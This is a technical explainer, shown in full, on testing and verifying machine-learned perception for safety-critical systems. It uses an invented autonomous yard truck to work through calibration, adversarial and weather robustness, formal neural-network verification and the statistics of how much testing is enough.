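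Changing the design would probably cost less. If the laser scanner failed to catch 1 in 1,000 of the detector's misses instead of 1 in 100, the detector's budget would rise to 1%, and the same curve would then give 16,000 encounters. The scanner's lower failure rate would need its own evidence.

When a model's error is plotted against the amount of training data, the level at which the error stops falling matters as much as how fast it falls. According to the National Academies, a curve that is still improving is a sign that more data would help. Once it flattens, a better camera or better labelling is more likely to help. Developers also need a separate curve for each important condition, because another 10,000 daytime encounters may do little to improve detection of people crouching in the dark.

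### What synthetic data can and cannot fill

Engineers can fill gaps they have already identified in their data with synthetic data, which comes from a simulator or from altering real recordings. For example, a simulator can show a person crouching beside a trailer at 20 lux in hundreds of different outfits, with exact labels and no risk to anyone. The National Academies note that simulation is often necessary for rare and dangerous scenarios, and also recommend altering backgrounds to break accidental correlations, such as the one between people and orange vests.

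Simulated data can't show how often a situation occurs in the yard, or include situations that nobody thought to simulate. Simulated images may also lack the glare and lens dirt of the real camera, so a detector that does well on simulated people may do worse on real ones. For the yard truck, simulated encounters could fill the empty row for training, but the testers would still want real encounters in that row.

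Even simple alterations to images can have mixed effects. The EASA project had only 37 photographs of lightning damage and added 20 altered copies of each. The researchers plotted the images using principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few numbers that capture most of the variation. The lightning images had been thinly scattered but now filled a continuous region, which the researchers took as a sign of better completeness. The dent images, with five copies each, formed a different pattern from the originals, which suggested that they had become less representative. Neither plot shows whether the detector finds more damage, and altered copies cannot add types of lightning mark that are absent from the 37 photographs.

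### Freezing the data and tracing events from the field

Before the final training run, developers freeze each dataset. They give it a version number and a checksum, a short code, calculated from the files, that changes if anyone alters them. Later corrections go into a new version. The lineage record links each example to its recording, its annotator and any edits, and each model to the exact dataset, code and settings that produced it.

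Data collection and retraining continue after release, in a process the National Academies call the "outer loop". One reason is that nobody can check before deployment whether the training data varied in all the ways that matter (Finding 3-7).

A detector cannot report a person it has missed, so the truck needs another trigger for saving data. One good trigger is the scanner applying the brakes when the detector has reported nobody. If the detector only just meets its budget of one missed person per 100,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 100 trucks, each working 4,000 hours a year, would miss about four people a year. The scanner should detect nearly all of them.

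For each such event, the truck should save the camera frames from several seconds before and after, the output of both sensors, the brake commands, the speed, the light level and the software and model versions. It should also save a random sample of ordinary driving. Engineers could count failures from the event records alone, but they need the random sample to estimate how often encounters happen and in what conditions, and to detect drift from the logs.

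Suppose the scanner stops a truck for a mechanic crouching beside a trailer one evening. An engineer runs the saved frames through the archived model to confirm the miss, then traces it back through the records.

| What the engineer needs to know | Source | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use | Truck's log | Detector version 2.3 |
| Whether the truck was inside its domain | Light and weather log | Yes: 26 lux, dry |
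| Requirement that applied | Requirements register | Report by 8 metres, at most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters |
| Similar training examples | Lineage record for version 2.3 | None of people crouching after dark |
| Similar tests | Test records | None |

In this case the cause lies in the data requirements. With different entries, the engineer might have found a wrong label, or a truck working outside its domain. The AMLAS method of Paterson and colleagues lets engineers return to an earlier stage in this way. When verification shows that a component breaks its safety requirements under some conditions, they may revise the requirements and collect more data.

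The event then becomes a test that every later version must pass. If the developers also train on the same frames, passing shows only that the detector has learned that one scene. So the testers need to stage new encounters of the same kind, with different people and trailers, and keep that data out of training.

### Digital engineering in US defence

Tracing an event this way is slow if the requirements, models, datasets and test results are in separate documents at separate companies. In US defence, "digital engineering" means keeping such records as connected digital models and data throughout a system's life. For a learned component, the connected records have to include the training data, which the government may not own.

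Government testers often treat a system as a black box, feeding it inputs and comparing the outputs with what they expect. In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, Freeman and Wach (2023) hypothesize that testers would need fewer samples if they had the model, fewer still if they also had the training data and algorithms, and fewest if they had the system models and other digital engineering records as well. A buyer could then weigh the price of the data rights against the cost of the extra testing needed without them.

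The yard truck example shows why this is plausible. A tester who has seen the coverage table would go straight to testing people crouching in the dark, whereas one sampling encounters at random would need 200, on average, to find the first such case. But testers who plan around the developers' records may also come to overlook the same things the developers did.

Freeman and Wach set up small trials of their framework, using an off-the-shelf image detector on football video and on road traffic filmed by two inexpensive drones. Both stood in for the military task of spotting a possible attacker. The detector came with no record of how it had been tested, so they could not tell how far its earlier results applied to the new task and had to test it further. The trials illustrate the method but do not measure how much testing such records would save.

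## Testing and verifying the learned component

The yard truck's developers now have a frozen detector, a budget of one missed person per 1,000 encounters, and test data collected by a separate team. No single test can show that the detector meets its budget throughout its domain, so testers combine methods that estimate how often it fails with methods that look for a particular weakness. Formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region, but engineers can rarely state the region they care about.

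### Error in each scenario

The basic test is to run the detector on labelled recordings of each scenario and count the misses. According to the National Academies, the main goal of verification is to show that the system reaches the required performance in every scenario. These invented results cover the truck's four conditions.

| Condition | Share of encounters in the yard | Test encounters | Missed | Miss rate |
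|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, standing or walking | 90% | 4,000 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Day, crouching | 5% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Dark, standing or walking | 4.5% | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Dark, crouching | 0.5% | 200 | 6 | 3% |

The detector missed 15 people in 6,200 encounters, or 0.24%, which is over its budget of 0.1%. But the testers had deliberately included a larger share of rare cases than occurs in real use. Weighting each row by its share of real encounters gives a miss rate of 0.093%, just within the budget. If the budget applies to each scenario separately, the detector passes only in the first row, and in the last row it misses people 30 times as often as allowed.

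These rates hold only for conditions like those tested, and a rate based on two misses is very uncertain.

### Calibration

A detector usually attaches a confidence to each detection, which the braking software can use to decide how cautiously to drive. The confidence is calibrated if detections with a stated confidence of p are right with frequency p:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

To test this, engineers group the detections by stated confidence and compare each group with the truth. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

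ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in group b − stated confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in group b and N is the total. Suppose the truck's detector produces these 1,000 detections (invented):

| Stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 576 | 96% |
| 90% | 300 | 264 | 88% |
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.9 percentage points. Despite this seemingly small error, the top group contains 24 wrong detections, while its stated confidence implies only 6. A braking rule that relies on 99% confidence would be wrong four times as often as its designers expected.

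The National Academies describe two simple corrections. Platt scaling passes the detector's score through a curve with two adjustable numbers, and temperature scaling extends the idea to several classes, usually by dividing all the scores by one number. Both need very little data, but their simple curves cannot correct every pattern of error. In the example, a temperature of about 1.45 lowers the stated 99% to the correct 96%, but it also lowers 90% to 82%, although 88% of those detections were right.

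Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For a 99% set, engineers might take 1,000 labelled examples and score how poorly the true answer fits the model's output in each. They use the 991st-lowest score as a cut-off, and the system lists every answer that scores no worse. The guarantee holds on average over inputs like those 1,000 examples, so the sets could contain the truth 99.5% of the time by day and much less often in the dark.

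A well-calibrated detector can still be unsafe. If 96% of a detector's reports are right and it gives every report 96% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence values don't help distinguish right reports from wrong ones. The test above also leaves out people the detector never reported, because a missing detection has no confidence value.

### Noise, weather and deliberate perturbation

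In a robustness test, engineers alter test images by a measured amount and record how the miss rate rises with the size of the change. For the truck, they might add sensor noise, blur and simulated rain in steps, taking the rain somewhat past the domain's limit of 5 mm per hour. If the miss rate rose steeply at 6 mm per hour, the truck would have little margin for error in measuring the rain.

The resulting curve holds for those images and that model of rain, so testers need some real recordings to check it.

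Random noise is a fairly mild test because its effects on different pixels partly cancel out. An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to cause an error. The usual way to find one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts by calculating how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error L. It then moves every pixel a step α in the harmful direction, trims any change larger than a limit ε, and repeats:

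x ← clip(x + α × sign(∇ₓL))

If a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack finds an image that fools the network, the weakness is real, but a better attack might still succeed where PGD finds nothing. According to the National Academies, the best models on RobustBench, a public benchmark of such attacks, classified little more than 70% of images correctly under attack. They also note that stickers and similar physical changes have fooled vision systems outside the laboratory.

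The National Academies consider resistance to small pixel changes useful against malicious attackers, but they consider changes such as weather more relevant in most applications. For example, a truck in a fenced yard needs to work well in rain and low sun more than it needs to resist an attacker who can edit its camera feed.

### Spurious correlations

In Finding 3-6, the National Academies call for tests to check that a component has not learned spurious correlations, which they say will require better test data and better ways of explaining a network's outputs. For example, a detector that recognises orange vests instead of people can pass every other test if the people in the test images are wearing orange vests.

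A mutation test changes something that should not affect the result and keeps everything else the same. In an invented example, testers stage 500 encounters twice, with the same people in the same places, first in orange vests and then in blue. The detector finds the person both times in 460 encounters, only in orange in 35, only in blue in 1, and neither time in 4. If colour made no difference, the 36 encounters with differing results should split about evenly, so a split of 35 to 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

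The test works only for shortcuts that somebody suspects. Editing the images instead of restaging the scene can also leave traces that affect the detector.

Explanation methods can suggest possible faults in a network. Some highlight the regions of an image that most influenced the output, and others identify the most influential training examples. But when a person is wearing a vest, a highlighted torso doesn't show whether the network has learned to recognise people or vests. The National Academies compare these methods to debuggers, which are useful but labour-intensive, and call for versions that scale.

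### Searching for failures

Random simulation is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If the truck struck a person in one encounter in 100,000, testers would need 100,000 simulated encounters, on average, to see one strike. Search-based testing uses the result of each run to choose the next, so it moves towards conditions that bring the truck closer to a collision.

Adaptive stress testing applies this idea to sequences of events. Engineers supply a simulator, a list of possible disturbances and the probability of each. At every time step, a learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as glare or a change in a person's walking speed. It receives a reward for causing a collision, a smaller one for a near miss, and a penalty for choosing unlikely disturbances. Among sequences that end in a collision, it tries to maximise

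Σ ln p(dₜ)

where p(dₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. The output is a list of failures with the most plausible first. For the invented truck, a strike caused by five unrelated dropped frames, each with probability 0.01, has probability 10⁻¹⁰. A strike caused by one spell of glare with probability 10⁻⁴ would rank far above it, and the engineers would deal with glare first.

A collision found by guided search shows that the simulated system can fail, and engineers then have to check whether the real one would too. The search looks for collisions, so the number it finds does not give a failure rate. For example, 40 collisions in 1,000 guided runs do not mean that the truck would hit 4% of the people it encounters.

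A search that finds no violations is also weak evidence of safety. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on the search method. One entrant, SobolBox, tries well-spread inputs and then refines the most promising ones. It found 42 of 47 known violations in networks with five inputs, but only 203 of 662 in networks with 30. It had less time per problem on the 30-input networks, which may explain part of the drop. SuperSimple, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD), found all 662. On a benchmark built to hide violations from PGD, SuperSimple found none, while the competition's winner found 45.

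### Formal verification

Formal verification checks whether a trained network satisfies a property, which specifies a region of inputs and a set of outputs forbidden for those inputs. A verifier may prove that no input in the region produces a forbidden output, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

For a worked example, suppose the truck has a tiny network that estimates how far a person is to the side of its centreline (invented). The input x is the person's position in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. The network has two neurons, and its output is their sum:

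h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The input region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, where the truck would hit the person. The forbidden output is y > 1.5, because the truck would then treat the person as clear of its path.

The constraint solver looks for a value of x that satisfies all these conditions at once. Each of the two neurons either passes its input on (active) or outputs zero (inactive), so there are four cases.

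| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| active | active | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

No case allows y > 1.5, so the property holds for all the infinitely many positions in the region. If the forbidden output were y > 0.8, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

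**Bound propagation** passes ranges through the network instead of listing the cases. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range includes forbidden values, so it doesn't prove the property, even though y could reach 2 only if the person were on both sides at once. Better tools keep track of how each neuron depends on x by bounding its output with a straight line. Over this region, h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. If the lines are still too loose, a tool splits the region or a neuron's two cases and tries again on each part, which is called branch and bound.

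*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made constraint solving practical for small but useful networks, where earlier tools could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It lets the neuron equations fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repair is not enough. In the worst case the work still doubles with each neuron, and Katz and colleagues prove the problem NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

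"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons. Among other properties, it proves that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

### The 2026 competition results

ACAS Xu has since become one of the easier benchmarks. Some of its 186 problems originally took days to solve, and runs on others never finished. Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each, and three tools solved them all, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks.

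The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. Almost a third of those problems concern tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without them it solved 91%. The table gives its results on some of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
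|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than network size. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16 but use more complicated arithmetic, and some of the VGGNet16 problems involve changing only one pixel. The solve rates also depend on how the organisers and contributors chose the problems. For the photograph benchmarks, they removed problems that a basic method could already prove.

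The year before, the National Academies had judged that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and had named large networks such as VGGNet16 as a challenge. The VGGNet16 results show progress on network size, but they do not extend the kinds of properties the tools can check.

A "proved" result also depends on the verifier being correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is much harder to check. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere,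 so its score needs independent confirmation. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to the boundary can be proved safe and still be unsafe on the deployed processor.

### What nobody can specify

For the yard truck, we need to prove that the detector reports a person whenever an image contains one. The two-neuron property was easy to state because x was a distance in metres. But a camera image is a list of pixel values, and nobody can write "there is a person here" as a constraint on them. The National Academies make the same point about a car in an image.

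Researchers therefore verify a property they can specify, usually that a network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of one photograph. A proof for 1,000 photographs covers 1,000 such regions and leaves out nearly every image that the truck's camera will record. The regions can be very small even when they describe a physical movement. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems. At full speed, the yard truck moves 0.4 metres between frames, which is 40,000 times as far.

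A generative network can help verify a network that interprets camera images. In one competition benchmark, a generative network draws a road scene from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. Verifiers can check the two networks together over a whole range of distances. The winning verifier solved 20 of 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generative network can draw, and someone still has to show that those pictures represent what a real camera records.

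Formal verification is therefore most useful for learned components whose inputs have a physical meaning, such as distances, speeds and angles. For example, two tools solved all 80 problems about whether a learned controller keeps a simplified model of a small drone stable. For the yard truck, engineers could verify a small network that chooses the braking force from distance and speed, but they would have to rely on testing for the detector.

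### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Whether the neuron coverage measures described earlier are useful depends on whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. The two-neuron network shows why they might not. Suppose training had produced a faulty version, y = h₁ + 2h₂. Tests at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 make each neuron active once and inactive once, so coverage is 100%. Both tests pass, with outputs of 0.5 and 1.0. But at x = −0.9 the output is 1.8, and the truck would drive at a person it should brake for.

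Coverage records which neurons were active, but this fault depends on how strongly one of them responded. Finer measures that divide each neuron's range into bands would prompt more tests of this network. They would help less in a large network, which has far too many combinations of neurons to cover.

A fair experiment on whether coverage predicts fault-finding has to compare test sets of the same size. Larger sets tend to have higher coverage and find more faults, so size alone could explain a correlation between the two. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude from discussions at a research seminar that neural coverage gives limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. This is expert judgement, not the result of a fault-finding experiment, but it fits the example. A developer who reports high coverage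 should also report which faults the extra tests found.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits a network's error on new inputs, given its error on the training data. One of the simplest applies when training chooses among H possible networks using n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose the truck's detector has one million weights of 32 bits each, so H is 2 to the power of 32 million and ln H is about 22 million. With 4,000 training encounters, the square root is about 53. The theorem then bounds the error rate at about 53, which rules nothing out because no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the square root to the detector's budget of 0.001 would take about 11 trillion encounters.

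The difficulty comes from using the same data to choose and judge the network. For a frozen network and 4,000 separate test encounters, H is 1, and the square root falls to about 0.019 at 95% confidence. That is still 19 times the budget, but it is meaningful, and better calculations exist for rare failures. Researchers have also derived tighter bounds for training data, for example from how far a network can be compressed without losing accuracy. These bounds can be useful for comparing training methods, but they usually remain well above the measured error.

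All these bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. The National Academies point out that theory based on this assumption no longer holds when the distribution changes, as it inevitably does in real use.

### When the component is a foundation model

A foundation model is a large model trained on very broad data and then used for many tasks. One example is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about an image. If the yard's operator replaced the truck's detector with a foundation model, the training data would no longer serve as a specification, because nobody collected it to meet the truck's data requirements. The testers might also be unable to rule out leakage if the supplier did not disclose the training data. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods far enough to give meaningful safety guarantees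 for foundation models.

Zheng and colleagues recommend moving the main effort from the model to the system around it. The model would produce a structured description of the scene instead of controlling the vehicle directly. Separate components would reason about that description and check it wherever engineers can define what counts as correct.

The interface would need to specify that when the model labels an object a pedestrian, it also supplies the evidence for the label, the place and time for which the label holds, its uncertainty, and the conditions in which it is reliable. A contract then states the conditions the model's inputs are assumed to meet and the requirements its outputs must satisfy. In an invented example, the yard truck's contract might require the reported distance to be within one metre of the true distance 99% of the time in light above 20 lux. Below 20 lux, the component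 must report "unknown" instead of a distance.

The earlier methods still apply, but engineers now use them to test the contract. They can measure the distance error in each scenario, check whether the 99% claim is well calibrated, and search for scenes that violate the contract. They can also use formal methods on the smaller components that act on the description. Zheng and colleagues suggest that foundation models could help write such contracts, provided engineers check the results for consistency, trace them to system requirements and compare them with observed behaviour.

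Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not show that a system built this way is safer. A structured description can also be well formed but wrong. If the model leaves out the mechanic crouching beside a trailer, a component that reasons correctly from the description will still drive on. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into these descriptions and advise engineers not to treat the descriptions as ground truth. The truck would still need its laser scanner, and testers would still have to count how often the model misses a person.

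## Calculating how much testing is enough

In daylight, the yard truck's detector missed 2 of the 4,000 people who were standing or walking, a rate of 0.05%. That is half its budget of 0.1%, but luck could explain the result. A detector that misses 0.157% of people would miss two or fewer in one of every twenty such tests. Testers need more encounters to rule out a rate above the budget, and the number is easiest to calculate when the detector misses no one.

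### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, whatever happened in the other trials. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that a system this bad would have at most a small chance, a, of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a, which gives n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

If the system passes all n trials, testers can claim with confidence 1 − a that its failure probability is below p. At 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and n is about 3/p. The table applies the rule to the invented yard truck, with one encounter per 100 hours and a fleet of 100 trucks that each work 4,000 hours a year.

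| Claim | Encounters without failure | Operating hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300,000 | 9 months |
| Braking chain fails fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 299,600 | 30 million | 75 years |

Staged encounters are much quicker. At ten minutes each, 2,995 encounters would take about 500 hours, but 299,600 would take nearly six years of testing day and night.

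Allowing one miss raises the number of encounters needed to test the detector from 2,995 to about 4,740. Before they start, testers have to decide how many misses to allow. If they plan for 2,995 encounters but extend the test to 4,740 when they see a single miss, a detector that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A detector is also unlikely to pass unless its miss rate is well below the limit. One that misses 1 person in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to 74%.

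A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) tested a network that classifies defects in X-ray images of welds. It recognised all 60 welds with a defect called lack of penetration, but by the zero-failure rule its miss rate for that defect could still be as high as 4.9%. The paper includes this kind of uncertainty when it compares the costs of using the network, a human inspector or a mixture of the two. A developer using this approach could stop testing once more results would be unlikely to change which option they choose.

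### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Aircraft systems often need far lower failure rates than the truck. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

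Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculate that if that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that returns diminish because frequent faults show up early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely caused a failure. In their example, a command and control system's mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose nearly 12-fold.

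Littlewood and Strigini also work out what an observer with no prior opinion about a system can infer from failure-free running. After the system has run for t hours without failing, the observer can expect an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch the system run for a billion hours without failing.

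Systems that act rarely are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could reach the aircraft target in 16 days if the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

If the redundant parts of a system fail independently, engineers can test each part to a modest level and multiply the failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli consider a system that takes a majority vote among three versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million executions. At one execution per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but its failure probability per hour could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they don't. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often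 than they would have if their failures were independent.

The yard truck has the same problem. Its braking chain meets the budget of 1 in 100,000 only if the laser scanner catches 99% of the people the detector misses. To show this at 95% confidence, the scanner would have to catch 299 such people in a row. A detector that just meets its budget misses one person in 1,000 encounters, so 299 misses would take about 299,000 encounters. That is almost exactly as many as a direct test of the whole chain would need. Testers could save time by restaging known misses, but future misses may not resemble them.

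Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), apply the zero-failure rule to cars. In the United States, 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

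### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything the developers learned before the test. Bayesian inference can include it, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, which specifies how probable the assessor considers every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify such a distribution. If they choose one for convenience and the test then produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the distribution's shape.

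Conservative Bayesian inference requires less prior information. The version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) needs only a prior confidence θ that the system meets a demanding goal ε, and a lower bound on the failure rate of any real system. Infinitely many prior distributions fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.

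When there are no failures, that distribution has only two points. It places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the bound the assessor wants to claim, because a bad system is hardest to detect there. The probability that the failure rate is acceptable is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the invented truck, let p be 1 in 1,000 and ε be 1 in 10,000. The number of encounters needed for 95% confidence varies greatly with the prior.

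| Prior confidence that the detector meets the 1-in-10,000 goal | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

A miss removes most of the benefit of prior confidence. Suppose the lowest possible miss rate is one in a million encounters. After a miss, the least favourable prior puts the good detector's miss rate at that floor instead of at ε. A good detector would then almost never miss, so the miss is strong evidence that the detector is bad. The number of encounters required rises from 830 to about 7,660 with 90% prior confidence, but only from 2,995 to 4,740 without any prior.

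The amount of testing a car needs also depends on the assessor's prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues set a goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and calculate how far a car must drive without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, it must drive 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With 10% confidence, it must drive 476 million. However long the test, the method never supports a bound on the death rate below the goal, because the assessor has claimed no knowledge about lower rates.

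(The two kinds of 95% also mean different things. In the zero-failure rule, the figure limits how often a bad system would pass. In the Bayesian calculation, it is the probability that this particular system is good enough, given the prior.)

Nearly everything therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that shows how hard it is to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight similar projects, all known to have met the same goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for prior confidence in simple safety subsystems without learned components, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. In the truck, 90% would be easier to defend for the scanner than for the detector.

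### Importance sampling

A guided search for collisions gives no failure rate, but importance sampling does. It makes the dangerous conditions common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the conditions in use / probability of the conditions in the simulation

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

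Suppose strong glare affects 1 yard encounter in 10,000, and the truck then strikes the person one time in ten. Glare therefore causes strikes in 1 encounter in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about ten million runs to produce 100 of them. If testers instead put glare into half the runs, each glare run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. They could expect 100 strikes in 2,000 runs, and the estimate would be

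100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 10⁻⁵

The sampling error is about 20% either way, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

If a weight is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and the simulation won't reveal the error. For example, if the loading docks face the evening sun, glare might actually affect 1 encounter in 1,000. The true figure would then be 10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate, and extra runs would only narrow the error bar around the wrong number. The weights therefore have to come from measurements in the yard.

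The method also estimates the probability of only those failures that the testers targeted. If the truck struck nobody in the other 1,000 runs, which had no glare, the zero-failure rule means that the probability of a strike without glare could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is 300 times the budget for the whole braking chain. The estimate leaves out any condition that the simulator never generates, and it applies to the yard only if the simulator is accurate.

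### Independence, representative trials and a fixed system

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose testers stage 3,000 encounters, 150 with each of 20 people, and record no misses. If the detector either always detects a given person or never does, perhaps because of their clothing, the test amounts to only 20 independent trials. The zero-failure rule would then give an upper limit of 14% on the miss rate, not 0.1%. The effective number of trials is probably between 20 and 3,000, and testers can raise it by varying the people, trailers and days.

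*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to account for doubt about whether trials are independent. It adds a second unknown, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one failed, and lets assessors state how confident they are that the trials influence one another.

The trials also have to match the mixture of conditions in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that results from one environment do not predict its reliability in another. Even a perfectly representative test can miss a weakness. Among 2,995 typical yard encounters, about 15 would involve someone crouching in the dark. A detector that misses 3% of such people would still have a 63% chance of finding all 15. Testing each dangerous condition against its own target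 would expose the weakness, but each target needs 3/p encounters in that condition.

The system must also stay the same throughout the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all test results used to support a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software, so retraining the detector after encounter 2,000 would strictly mean restarting the test.

Assessors also need records that show the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that claims based on logs without this detail can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to use the data cautiously. For the truck, such a log would not show whether a failure was a missed person or a needless stop. Needless stops are hard to identify anyway. If the truck brakes and nobody is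 hurt, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the model they use.

### Separate estimates for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates a separate failure rate for each situation, such as rain at night, by counting the successes and failures in that situation. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits each success or failure between the possible situations. For example, if the vehicle is 80% likely to be in rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

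For each situation, the method produces an expected success rate and an uncertainty value, which in its simplest form are

expected rate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (trials + 2)

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles with known failure rates in eight situations, and the estimates moved towards the true values. They then tested an image detector on a public collection of driving photographs and counted how many of the pictured people it found.

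| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

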